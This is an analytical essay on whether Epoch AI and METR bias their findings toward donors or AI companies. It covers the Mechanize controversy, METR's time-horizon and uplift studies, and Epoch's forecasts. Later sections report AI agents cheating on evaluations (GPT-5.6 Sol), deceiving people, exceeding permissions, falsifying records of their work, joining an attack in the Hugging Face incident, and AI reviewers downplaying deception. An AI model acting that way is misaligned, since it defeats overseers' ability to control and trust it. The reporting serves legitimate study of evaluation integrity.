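This is relevant to Epoch because Google DeepMind is one of its clients. Besiroglu helped to run Epoch while it was writing the FrontierMath problems, and he may well have read some of them. Google is not allowed to see those problems without OpenAI's permission. His possible knowledge of them matters less now that the best models solve nearly all of the hardest tier, but Epoch's readers may reasonably ask how it handles the private material that departing staff remember.

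### Did safety-minded donors pay for Mechanize's preparation?

The most common complaint was that donors had funded research to help the world cope with AI, and the researchers then used what they learned to speed AI up. One person on X told Besiroglu that the launch seemed to confirm that Epoch's research was "directly feeding into frontier capability work". Holly Elmore, who directs the protest group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor.

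Coefficient Giving was by far Epoch's largest donor, so its money helped pay Mechanize's founders while they studied how AI might automate jobs. It did not fund Mechanize. One critic wrote that the founders basically took Coefficient Giving's money to develop a startup idea, but later withdrew the suggestion that Coefficient Giving had knowingly funded this. The critic also looked for evidence that the founders had built anything for automating jobs while at Epoch, and found only research on what automation would mean for the economy.

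There is some evidence that Epoch AI did more practical work. In June 2025 it disclosed that it had run pilot benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, which are close to what Mechanize set out to build. Either pilot could have taught the founders which tasks current models fail at and how to grade them. It is not known who at Epoch worked on the pilots. Epoch had other reasons to run them. METR, which worries about AI risk and does not want to automate jobs, paid Epoch for a software engineering benchmark the same year.

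The most important question for the donors is whether Mechanize took any of this work with it. Sevilla wrote that if staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, "we might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". He did not say whether Epoch had made such a deal with Mechanize. A forum user wrote that a post on X implied Mechanize had bought intellectual property from Epoch, but this is weak evidence.

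Mechanize doesn't appear in Epoch's published list of clients. Epoch may have sold it nothing, the sale may have been worth less than $30,000, the threshold below which Epoch can leave out an engagement, or Epoch may not count selling its own past work as a collaboration. Epoch could easily clarify this. If there was a sale, outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the price was fair, because Mechanize's chief executive had just been Epoch's associate director.

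Some people defended the founders by arguing that the company would make no difference, since startups with enormous ambitions are common and most fail. That argument looks weaker now that Google has spent so much on the company's staff and technology. It is still unclear how much faster AI will advance as a result. Google mainly wants to catch up with its competitors in coding, which would not by itself advance the frontier, but a stronger Google would push the others to go faster.

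### Did the founders' views shape Epoch's work?

Critics also wondered whether people who wanted automation to come soon had steered Epoch's forecasts and its choice of benchmarks. The founders did publish their opinions there. While they worked at Epoch, its newsletter carried an essay arguing that most of AI's value will come from broad automation of ordinary work. Mechanize's announcement centers on the same argument. The company wrote that it was betting that "the lion's share of value" would come from ordinary labor and not from "geniuses in a data center", a phrase associated with Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

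Epoch also gave the founders a lot of time on its podcast. Barnett and Erdil debated the future of AI in one long episode. A listener who shares some of their doubts thought that by the end they were close to mocking the traditional arguments about AI risk. Another listener heard one of the founders say on Epoch's YouTube channel that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) was 30 to 40 years away.

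So anyone who followed Epoch closely could have learned the founders' views before April 2025, which makes it harder to accuse them of hiding an agenda. Readers could also treat the essay as an opinion signed by its writers. Epoch's databases are different, because a researcher's view of automation has little to do with how many chips a company bought.

The choice of benchmarks leaves more room for personal views, because someone must decide which abilities to measure. Besiroglu helped make those decisions as associate director. But FrontierMath took up most of Epoch's effort in his last year, a strange choice for someone who thought ordinary office work mattered more than brilliant research. Since he left, Epoch has put more effort into unsolved mathematics. If Mechanize's founders had steered Epoch's program toward their later business, Epoch would probably have made more benchmarks of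 office work and fewer of number theory.

During the argument over Mechanize, Sevilla said he personally favored faster AI development so that people alive now, including his older relatives, could benefit from it. He said he had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned. He said he would refuse to delay AI by a century even if that cut the chance of a bad outcome from 15% to 1%, though he did not think anyone faced that choice. He also said his colleagues disagreed with one another, and he had turned down opportunities at AI companies because Epoch's work seemed more useful.

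The departure of three optimists therefore did not leave pessimists in charge of Epoch. Sevilla has pointed out that writers who expect AI to be far more dangerous than he does have relied heavily on Epoch's data. That is better evidence that the data is impartial than any balance of opinion among the staff, since people with opposite aims are unlikely to use figures they think are slanted.

### Did the founders have a reason to forecast fast automation?

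The founders had a reason to make automation look valuable, and a weaker one to make it look close. A company that sells training environments does best if its customers believe that AI cannot do most jobs yet but could with better training data. If models were about to learn office work anyway, customers would not need the environments. Mechanize made roughly this case in its announcement, describing current models as unreliable and unable to carry out long plans, and offering its environments as the solution.

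The founders' forecasts fit this pattern, and were longer than many in the field. They told the *New York Times* in 2025 that full automation could take 10 to 30 years. On Patel's podcast, Besiroglu and Erdil argued for later dates than Patel himself expected. One might expect people trying to excite investors to promise it sooner. AI safety people also tend to find such long forecasts complacent, so the same forecasts can look self-interested to one critic and disappointingly sober to another.

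The timing of the founders' move matters more than its direction, but it isn't public when they began planning the company. If any of them already had it in mind when they wrote for Epoch about the value of automation, readers should have been told, just as they would want to know if someone praising a stock owned it. Even a sincere essay can promote a company to investors. Epoch promises to disclose who sponsors its research, but that promise doesn't cover an employee's plans for a business.

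Chris Leong, who wrote several posts about Mechanize on the EA Forum, described a more general problem, which is that optimists about AI can get rich by acting on their opinion, because they can found or join AI companies. A reply in his discussion called this difference in "returns to optimism" toxic to honest inquiry, even among people with good intentions, because it rewards optimists for not changing their minds. Mechanize was later valued at $500 million, when investors put in $9.1 million for less than 2% of the company, which left the rest to the founders, their staff and earlier backers.

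Researchers can also have a financial incentive to be pessimistic about AI. Donors fund research on AI catastrophe, and a researcher who decides the danger is slight may find it harder to get a grant. Epoch's staff face both incentives, and the one favoring AI companies probably pays much better.

### How Epoch and the founders replied

Epoch first responded by reposting the announcement on X and wishing the founders luck, which some critics took as an endorsement. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) reported complaints about both Mechanize's mission and the damage to Epoch's reputation. It also quoted an Epoch director's post that a "comms crisis" was just what they wanted for their birthday.

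Sevilla gave a considered reply seven weeks later, writing that Epoch is "not a company incubator". He said it was natural for staff to grow in directions beyond the organization, and that Epoch was glad to employ people with different beliefs and to part ways when their work no longer fit its mission. His other example was Marius Hobbhahn, who had left to create Apollo Research.

The comparison is good in some respects. Hobbhahn used what he had learned at Epoch to start an organization with strong views about AI, and the AI safety community did not object because it agreed with him. One commenter made a similar point about the accusations of betrayal, arguing that most critics really disliked the side the founders had chosen. Breaking a specific promise would have been wrong whichever side Epoch or the founders were on, the commenter said, but nobody had produced such a promise.

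The cases differ in other respects. Hobbhahn was one person, while the Mechanize group had four, two of whom stayed at Epoch after announcing their company. Apollo depends on evaluating AI systems, while Mechanize sells developers something that improves their models and could make its founders very rich. Sevilla's reply covers only opinions. A policy on outside business interests could have applied to both Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, whatever they believed about AI.

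The two departures show that Epoch's staff disagreed about what to do, but not that Epoch employs people with every kind of opinion about AI. Hobbhahn and the founders of Mechanize all expected AI to transform the world.

The founders defended Mechanize by defending automation itself. In its announcement, the company predicted explosive growth, much higher living standards and goods that nobody can imagine today. Besiroglu told TechCrunch that wages could rise, because people would be more valuable in roles that complement AI, and that people also have income from rents, dividends and government welfare. His point about wages is hard to reconcile with the company's goal, because if AI does all the work, as Mechanize intends, no complementary roles will be left. His defense would then depend on the other sources of income, and rents and dividends mostly go to people who already own assets.

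Barnett gave a fuller answer on the EA Forum after Leong criticized the decision to automate software engineering. He thought AI was unlikely to set off a runaway cycle by improving its own software, so automating programmers mattered mainly because they earn a large and growing share of white-collar wages. He added that even if he were wrong, faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive today, and he saw no predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them.

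Leong asked whether Barnett was confident enough to "bet the house on it", and why anyone would hurry a technology that was already moving so quickly. Leong and Barnett disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and how much weight to give people who don't exist yet, and Epoch's data could not settle the second question. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was more sympathetic to a narrower objection. He found it implausible that someone with the founders' views who wanted to do the most good would have chosen Mechanize, partly because other work would probably have achieved more and partly because of the harm to cooperation. Barnett's defense does not really answer this objection, which concerns the alternatives to Mechanize and does not dispute his beliefs.

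### Why it troubled donors

Epoch made Besiroglu its associate director, published Barnett and Erdil, and publicly wished them all well when they left to speed AI up. This counts against the suspicion that Epoch is an arm of the AI safety movement. An organization that enforced the movement's views would have chosen different people, and its director would have been unlikely to say, during the argument, that he wanted AI sooner.

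The same facts worried people who had supported Epoch because they feared AI. Epoch had raised money and recruited staff on the EA Forum, where readers could easily assume that it shared their concerns. One commenter noted that in early 2023 Epoch was seeking money to last until September 2025, so some of its work may have used donations from people who thought they were funding something closer to their own views. The commenter asked whether an organization that changes its outlook owes those donors a refund. Others replied that the donors had paid for data and forecasts and had received them.

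The second answer seems stronger on what is known. Epoch's early fundraising promised research that would help govern AI well, and Epoch produced that research. Donors who also wanted loyalty from the researchers could have asked for it. But Epoch did not declare its neutrality on AI progress until after Mechanize launched, and a donor in 2023 had little reason to ask.

Leong was more concerned about trust. He thought organizations that forecast AI benefit from employing people who doubt the risks, and that outsiders should be able to share information with those people freely. Both become harder if those employees might leave and use what they heard to build AI faster. He predicted that funders would find it harder to justify funding Epoch, since the case that its work does more good than harm had weakened.

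That prediction was wrong about the most important donor, Coefficient Giving, which has since made its largest grant to Epoch. The prediction may still hold for small donors, or for people who now tell Epoch's staff less than they used to, but outsiders can't measure either effect.

A participant in the same discussion thought Leong was asking for two incompatible things. If Epoch hires people who doubt that AI is dangerous, some of them will see nothing wrong with founding an AI company, but if it hires only people who fear AI, its forecasts will reflect what they already believed. Another replied that some people expect slow progress, or are unsure about it, and still don't want to speed it up. Such people exist, but hiring only them would mean screening researchers by their politics on AI, and Epoch could then hardly call itself neutral on AI progress.

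Epoch could reduce the damage without screening anyone. It could require staff to tell it when they start planning a company in the field, take them off related work from that day, and publicly disclose any sale of Epoch's work to a former employee. Sevilla's post contains none of these rules, though Epoch may have some of them internally.

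## Do their published results lean toward donors or AI companies?

METR's published results do not lean consistently toward its donors or toward AI companies. Its time horizon estimates for the newest models have tended to be too high, which suits both groups, but METR itself has published much of the evidence of this. In its risk reports, METR is blunt about what AI agents did and gentler about the companies that ran them. Outside mathematics, Epoch AI has published some findings that would disappoint donors, some that would disappoint AI companies, and some that would please both.

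### What each bias would predict

Donors who fear an AI catastrophe have reason to welcome alarming results, such as evidence that models are improving quickly or that agents deceive people. AI companies have reason to welcome high scores for their own models and mild findings about the dangers. Both groups therefore mostly favor results showing that AI is highly capable. If a study finds that a model can do a month of skilled work, a worried donor can cite it to press governments to act, and the company can cite it to sell the model.

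| Kind of result | What worried donors would like | What AI companies would like |
|---|---|---|
| Ability and speed of progress | High scores and fast trends | High scores, above all for their own models |
| Usefulness at work | Large gains | Large gains |
| Risk | Severe findings | Mild findings |

An inflated estimate of AI's abilities could therefore reflect the influence of either donors or AI companies, while a low estimate is evidence against both kinds of bias. Findings about risk are better for distinguishing donor influence from company influence.

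Kevin Bass makes the bluntest accusation of bias toward a company, claiming that METR's funding leads it to review Anthropic favorably. The reviews don't fit the accusation well, since METR called Anthropic's evidence on automated research inadequate even though it agreed with the company's conclusion.

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin accuses METR of overstating what AI can do. He argues that its graph of time horizons "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will soon replace workers or endanger people, and that it spread because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". He blames METR's methods and a receptive audience, and does not allege that donors asked for anything. METR did not comment on his arguments before he published them, though he credits its researchers with publicly discussing many limitations of their work.

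### The trial that found AI slowed programmers down

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who worked on projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Each programmer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill could not easily explain the result. METR paid them $150 an hour.

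Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts had predicted cuts of 38% to 39%, according to *METR*, the organization's profile on the mathematics website 3Blue1Brown. Even after finishing, the programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

Neither kind of bias would make this result more likely. Donors who expect AI to automate its own development would have preferred a large gain, and so would companies that sell coding tools. METR did benefit from publishing the result, since the trial got more press coverage than most of its work, but a small positive effect would have been much safer for an organization that had just announced rapid progress in AI coding.

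The evidence for a slowdown is weaker than the headline result suggests. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, allowed the effect of AI to vary and put the probability of a slowdown at only 66% to 79%. It concluded that the trial was compatible with both large slowdowns and large speedups.

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks, and METR now paid $50 an hour. Tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. They took the new programmers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

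METR (2026) told readers not to trust these figures. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others declined to join the trial. The tasks on which AI helped most were probably missing, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimates.

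METR's reasons for thinking the small gain it measured was too low rest on what the programmers themselves said, though a skeptic might notice that they favor the view its staff already held. METR did not replace its estimates with a higher number, and it called them "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It also listed problems that don't clearly push the estimates up or down, such as programmers who could not say how long a task took because they had worked on something else while the AI was running.

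METR's smaller studies also have mixed results. When METR ran an AI agent on some of the tasks from the first trial, the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. In March 2026, METR reported on *Notes*, its page for less polished research, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code that passes the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. AI companies advertise their scores on that benchmark, so the finding doesn't help them.

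Four months later, METR published an estimate more favorable to Anthropic. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled what its researchers could produce. Kwa assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. A note at the top says that the conclusion is Thomas Kwa's own opinion, that others at METR disagree, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no second human had. The note is honest, but Anthropic's own model was a poor choice for checking a claim that flatters Anthropic.

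### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's current suite has about 230 tasks, which take a skilled person anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half. The curve also gives the horizon for other success rates. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which for Claude Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%.

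The gap between those two figures explains one of the main criticisms, that few people would hand over work to a system that fails half the time. Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the measure, accepts that some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. METR (2026) published his list of the measure's limitations, including that a model with a horizon of several hours cannot reliably do every shorter task. Another reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded that METR's numbers overstate ability about tenfold at the 80% level, because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty.

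The shortage of long tasks is a more serious problem. Frontier models' horizons rose from one hour to about four during 2025, and METR's original suite had only 14 tasks in that range, as *How to game the METR plot* pointed out. The topics of those tasks were public, so an AI company could have trained its models on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Kwa wrote in January 2026 that the small number of tasks was becoming a problem, and that he did not know whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR's published interval for that model ran from under two hours to more than 20.

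METR replaced the suite that month. With the new tasks, the doubling time for horizons since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. Both donors and AI companies would prefer a faster trend, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the new tasks probably measured something slightly different because METR had no rigid criteria for choosing them. METR needed longer tasks anyway, and there is no sign that it chose them to get a faster trend. But without fixed criteria, outsiders can't rule that out, and METR can't fully rule out that its staff's expectations affected the choice.

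### Are the human times too long?

METR's horizons depend on accurate measurements of how long people take to do the tasks. Witkin mainly argues that these times are inflated. METR recruited its testers mostly through its staff's professional networks, used about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour. It offered a bonus for speed, but Witkin thinks most testers could earn more by working slowly. He also points to an appendix in METR's paper, where engineers who maintained a piece of METR's software fixed it 5 to 18 times faster than the testers did. If people with the right expertise need one hour for a "five-hour" task, a model that can do the task has a much less impressive horizon.

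Some choices on Kwa's list shortened the horizons instead. METR averaged the testers' times with the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very slow attempts. The ordinary mean would have made the times about 25% longer. METR also left out failed attempts, although a person giving up after five hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A group that wanted long horizons would have chosen differently on both. If the gap Witkin found applies to most tasks, neither choice comes close to offsetting the fivefold error, but that gap came from a few tasks on software the engineers knew very well.

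METR's usual defense is that the trend matters more than any single value. If every human time were twice too long, the line on the graph would be too high but have the right slope. Witkin replies that the errors are unlikely to be uniform, because experts might do long tasks several times faster but have little room to speed up on short ones. In that case, the true trend would be slower. One of Kwa's colleagues, Tom Cunningham, raised a related worry, that METR has estimated the lengths of most of its longest tasks without having people do them. I trust the claim that horizons have grown enormously since 2019 much more than any claim about how much they sped up in 2025.

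METR's original forecast was, if anything, too slow. The paper emphasized a doubling every seven months, but Kwa wrote that horizons grew about sixfold in the following nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher concluded that her software engineering forecasts for 2026, made only weeks earlier in mid-January, were much too conservative. People trying to frighten the public would be unlikely to make forecasts that were too low, though much of the evidence that these were too low comes from METR's own tests.

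### The March 2026 correction

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting software, a penalty that made the curves a little too flat. This raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones, so progress looked faster than it was. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, or about six weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days.

The error was therefore in the direction that both donors and companies would like. However, it also lowered the 80% horizons, which critics usually think are the better measure, so it is unlikely that anyone introduced it to make AI look impressive. METR then examined its other choices in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), by Alexander Barry, which shows how the horizons would have changed if METR had made different but reasonable decisions.

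| Change | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on 80% horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways of drawing the curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Using private tasks only | Similar for most models, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent models |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower, with a range of 0–60% | Perhaps 20% higher, with a range of 0–50% |

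Most of these changes would lower the 50% horizons of the newest models, so METR's best-known numbers are near the high end of what its data can support. Barry found that nearly all the alternatives fell within METR's published confidence intervals, but this is a weak defense because the intervals are so wide. The overstatement is also largest for the strongest models, since they are closest to the end of the task suite.

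Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of just under 12 hours on the whole suite but only 7 hours and 11 minutes without the tasks that METR had published. It did especially well on five public AI research tasks, and METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on them. Anthropic said no. Barry thought it more likely that a few tasks had an outsized effect on the result. METR had little choice but to take the company's word, and it kept the higher figure. But it also published the lower one, which a rival or critic could use against Anthropic.

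### The model METR could not score

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a clear test of how it behaves when a number is in doubt. METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The time horizon then depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating, and R&D World reported the three possible answers:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule.
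- 71 hours if METR leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- More than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR said it did not consider any of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 a robust measurement. It could have published the 71-hour estimate, the longest so far, with a footnote, and that would have made headlines. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the 11.3-hour estimate put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, so the standard rule did not favor OpenAI. METR's main finding, that the model cheated at a record rate, was also unflattering to OpenAI, and METR (2026) published it in a post that OpenAI's staff had to approve.

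The episode also shows that a seemingly minor rule can matter a lot. METR could have chosen any one of these three methods before the test and reported only that result without being accused of bias.

### What METR's headlines leave out

In its August 2025 notes on its choice of headline for the trial, METR also warns that hurried readers are likely to misunderstand data published without a conclusion. METR says it tries to be as accurate as possible at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. It also says it avoids chasing clicks or building tests mainly because they would provoke strong emotions.

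METR was careful to state the limits of its trial with programmers. In the title of the main graph, it specified the date of the AI tools and the kind of programmer, so that nobody would think AI slowed everyone down. It stated fewer limits in the most visible parts of its earlier time horizon work, and wrote that it wished it had been clearer about them in its blog post and elsewhere. Yet Witkin found that in the post, last updated in December 2025, METR still said it measured "the length of tasks AI agents can complete", without specifying that these were software tasks that a program can grade.

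The clearest sign of a lean in METR's work is probably where it stated the limits of two results. It put them in the title for the trial, which went against its staff's expectations, but further down for the time-horizon result, which fitted them. There is a more innocent explanation: the time-horizon result came first, and METR says the misunderstandings about it taught it to be careful with the trial. Even so, METR could have gone back and changed one sentence in the earlier work.

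METR disclosed more in the paper itself. It scored its tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble real work with unclear goals and other people involved, and reported that no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. He has a point, since this finding was at least as relevant to employers as the famous graph, though a single success rate would not have shown how quickly AI was improving.

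### What METR said about the companies it works with

METR's risk reports are neither very alarming nor reassuring, so they contain findings that both a donor looking for an emergency and a company looking for reassurance would dislike. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside the four participating companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but not a very robust one, and METR expected this to get worse within months. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which an agent had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

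METR was more cautious in writing about the companies themselves. It disclosed that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons of the companies' ability or safety, and let any company withdraw silently until it had approved the use of its information.

It is reasonable to drop a claim that you can't defend, but METR was also thinking about its relationships with the companies, which it says affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. The lack of comparisons most protects the company with the worst safeguards, because readers know that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality but can't tell which company had the weakest. This fits a lean toward AI companies better than anything else in METR's record.

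The Hugging Face investigation follows the same pattern. Wijk and colleagues were direct about what the agents did, but they did not investigate whether OpenAI had been careless. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and many joined the attack after recognizing that it fell outside their assigned tasks. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated included falsified records of what the agent had done, all on a small scale. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, and that many had started looking for ways to cheat because their own task was impossible.

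The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the transcripts. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the incident. Wijk and colleagues reported that one AI analyst described a plainly deceptive act without calling it deceptive, and that another, asked to check, suggested the first had been too harsh. The investigators found no evidence that either AI had lied. But such errors make OpenAI's agents look better than they were, and with over a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators could not have caught every one.

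One of the investigators wrote more freely in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, whose subtitle calls the attack "a major warning shot, and might be the last one we get". The official report's main findings contain no language like this. METR's review process may have removed a personal judgment that the evidence could not support, as it should. Or the prospect of working with OpenAI again may have made everyone choose calmer words. Either way, the METR staff's alarm did not dominate the report.

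### Epoch's record outside mathematics

Epoch's first well-known paper made AI progress look slower than people had thought. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, had estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which Epoch's founders published in 2022, used more data and put the doubling time at about six months. The slower figure was less exciting for companies and less frightening for the kind of donors Epoch would soon ask for money.

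Epoch's forecast about training data is its best example of self-correction. In 2022 its researchers warned that AI developers might run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the likely date for using up all public human-written text to between 2026 and 2032, after seeing evidence that developers could train on less carefully chosen web pages and use the same text several times. The first forecast was too pessimistic about AI progress, so it did not fit a bias toward either donors or AI companies. The correction made continued progress look easier, but Epoch made it before events forced the change and gave its reasons.

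Epoch's other long-range forecast is more convenient for everyone who pays it. In August 2024, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that companies could probably keep increasing the size of training runs at the same rate through 2030 if they were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors, chip companies and people worried about AI all have a use for that conclusion. It could still be right, and nobody will be able to check it fully until 2030. In 2025, however, Epoch's researchers estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, which contradicted the simple story that each new model is bigger than the last.

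Epoch has also published a finding that AI companies welcomed. In February 2025, it estimated that a typical ChatGPT question uses about 0.3 watt-hours of electricity, a tenth of the old three watt-hour estimate that journalists often repeated. OpenAI had been a client only months before. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later gave an average of 0.34 watt-hours, and Google reported 0.24 for a typical question to its own model. Both figures support Epoch's estimate, but the companies had a reason to report low numbers and did not let outsiders check them.

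Epoch's reviews of other people's benchmarks are mostly evidence against a lean toward AI companies. In 2025 it examined OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, and found that models could do many of the tasks without using the screen and mouse, and that some tasks contained serious errors. It also found that nearly half the problems in SWE-bench Verified came from one software project. In September 2026 it rated SWE-bench Verified as "Flawed". AI companies had used both benchmarks to promote new models, and some of those companies had paid Epoch. But the criticism probably did Epoch little harm, because it applied to all the companies equally and Epoch sells its own benchmarks.

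Epoch's recent work on programmers' output is less certain. Epoch examined the public code for OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and found that on a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced what would have taken an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. Epoch had three AI models estimate how long each change would have taken a person, using a method from Amy Deng of METR, and didn't time anyone doing the work. The companies that built the models gain if the estimates are high. Epoch worded the finding cautiously, but because it applied a METR method to OpenAI's code, the finding is not much of an independent check on METR.

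The two organizations also share a benchmark, MirrorCode, in which an AI agent must recreate a complex program without seeing its code. METR told its supporters that current agents can finish such tasks, which would take people weeks. Recreating an existing program is unusually easy to check, because the agent can compare its version with the original as it works. The result is therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on a project with no right answer to copy. METR made the same distinction in its risk report, which found agents much weaker on tasks that needed strategic judgment.

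### What a published record can't show

An organization can be biased even if every number it publishes is correct, because bias can also affect what it leaves unpublished and which questions it studies. Readers would not know if a company had withdrawn from METR's Frontier Risk Report halfway through, and they do not see the private reports that Epoch writes for some clients. METR did not ask which of its four partner companies was the most careless, and Epoch may have passed over projects that would have embarrassed a client.

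Small biases are also hard to see, but research in medicine shows how much they can add up. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared studies of drugs and medical devices by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to find that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

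Disclosure had not removed this difference. The reviewers had to know who the sponsors were to sort the studies, and other readers could usually have found out too. Checking the methods would not have helped much either, because the sponsored studies were about as well designed as the others by most standard measures, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less well with their own results. A sponsor can also influence a study through choices that look reasonable, such as testing a new drug against a weak dose of an old one.

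A lean of that size could not be detected in METR's work. If an unbiased evaluator would have published mild findings half the time, chance alone would typically move the share of mild findings among METR's 22 assessments by about 11 percentage points, so nobody could distinguish a true rate of 64% from luck. METR's assessments also lack a large group of independent assessments of the same models for comparison, and the medical review depended on having such a group.

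The comparison with medicine is imperfect because a drug company usually pays for the whole study and often designs it, whereas AI companies pay METR nothing for its assessments and do not write its tests. The effect on METR could therefore be much smaller. But drug trials have safeguards that AI evaluation mostly lacks, including public registers in which researchers must describe a trial before they run it. METR and Epoch could copy this by announcing each evaluation and its scoring rules in advance. If a company then withdrew or a result never appeared, people would at least know something was missing.
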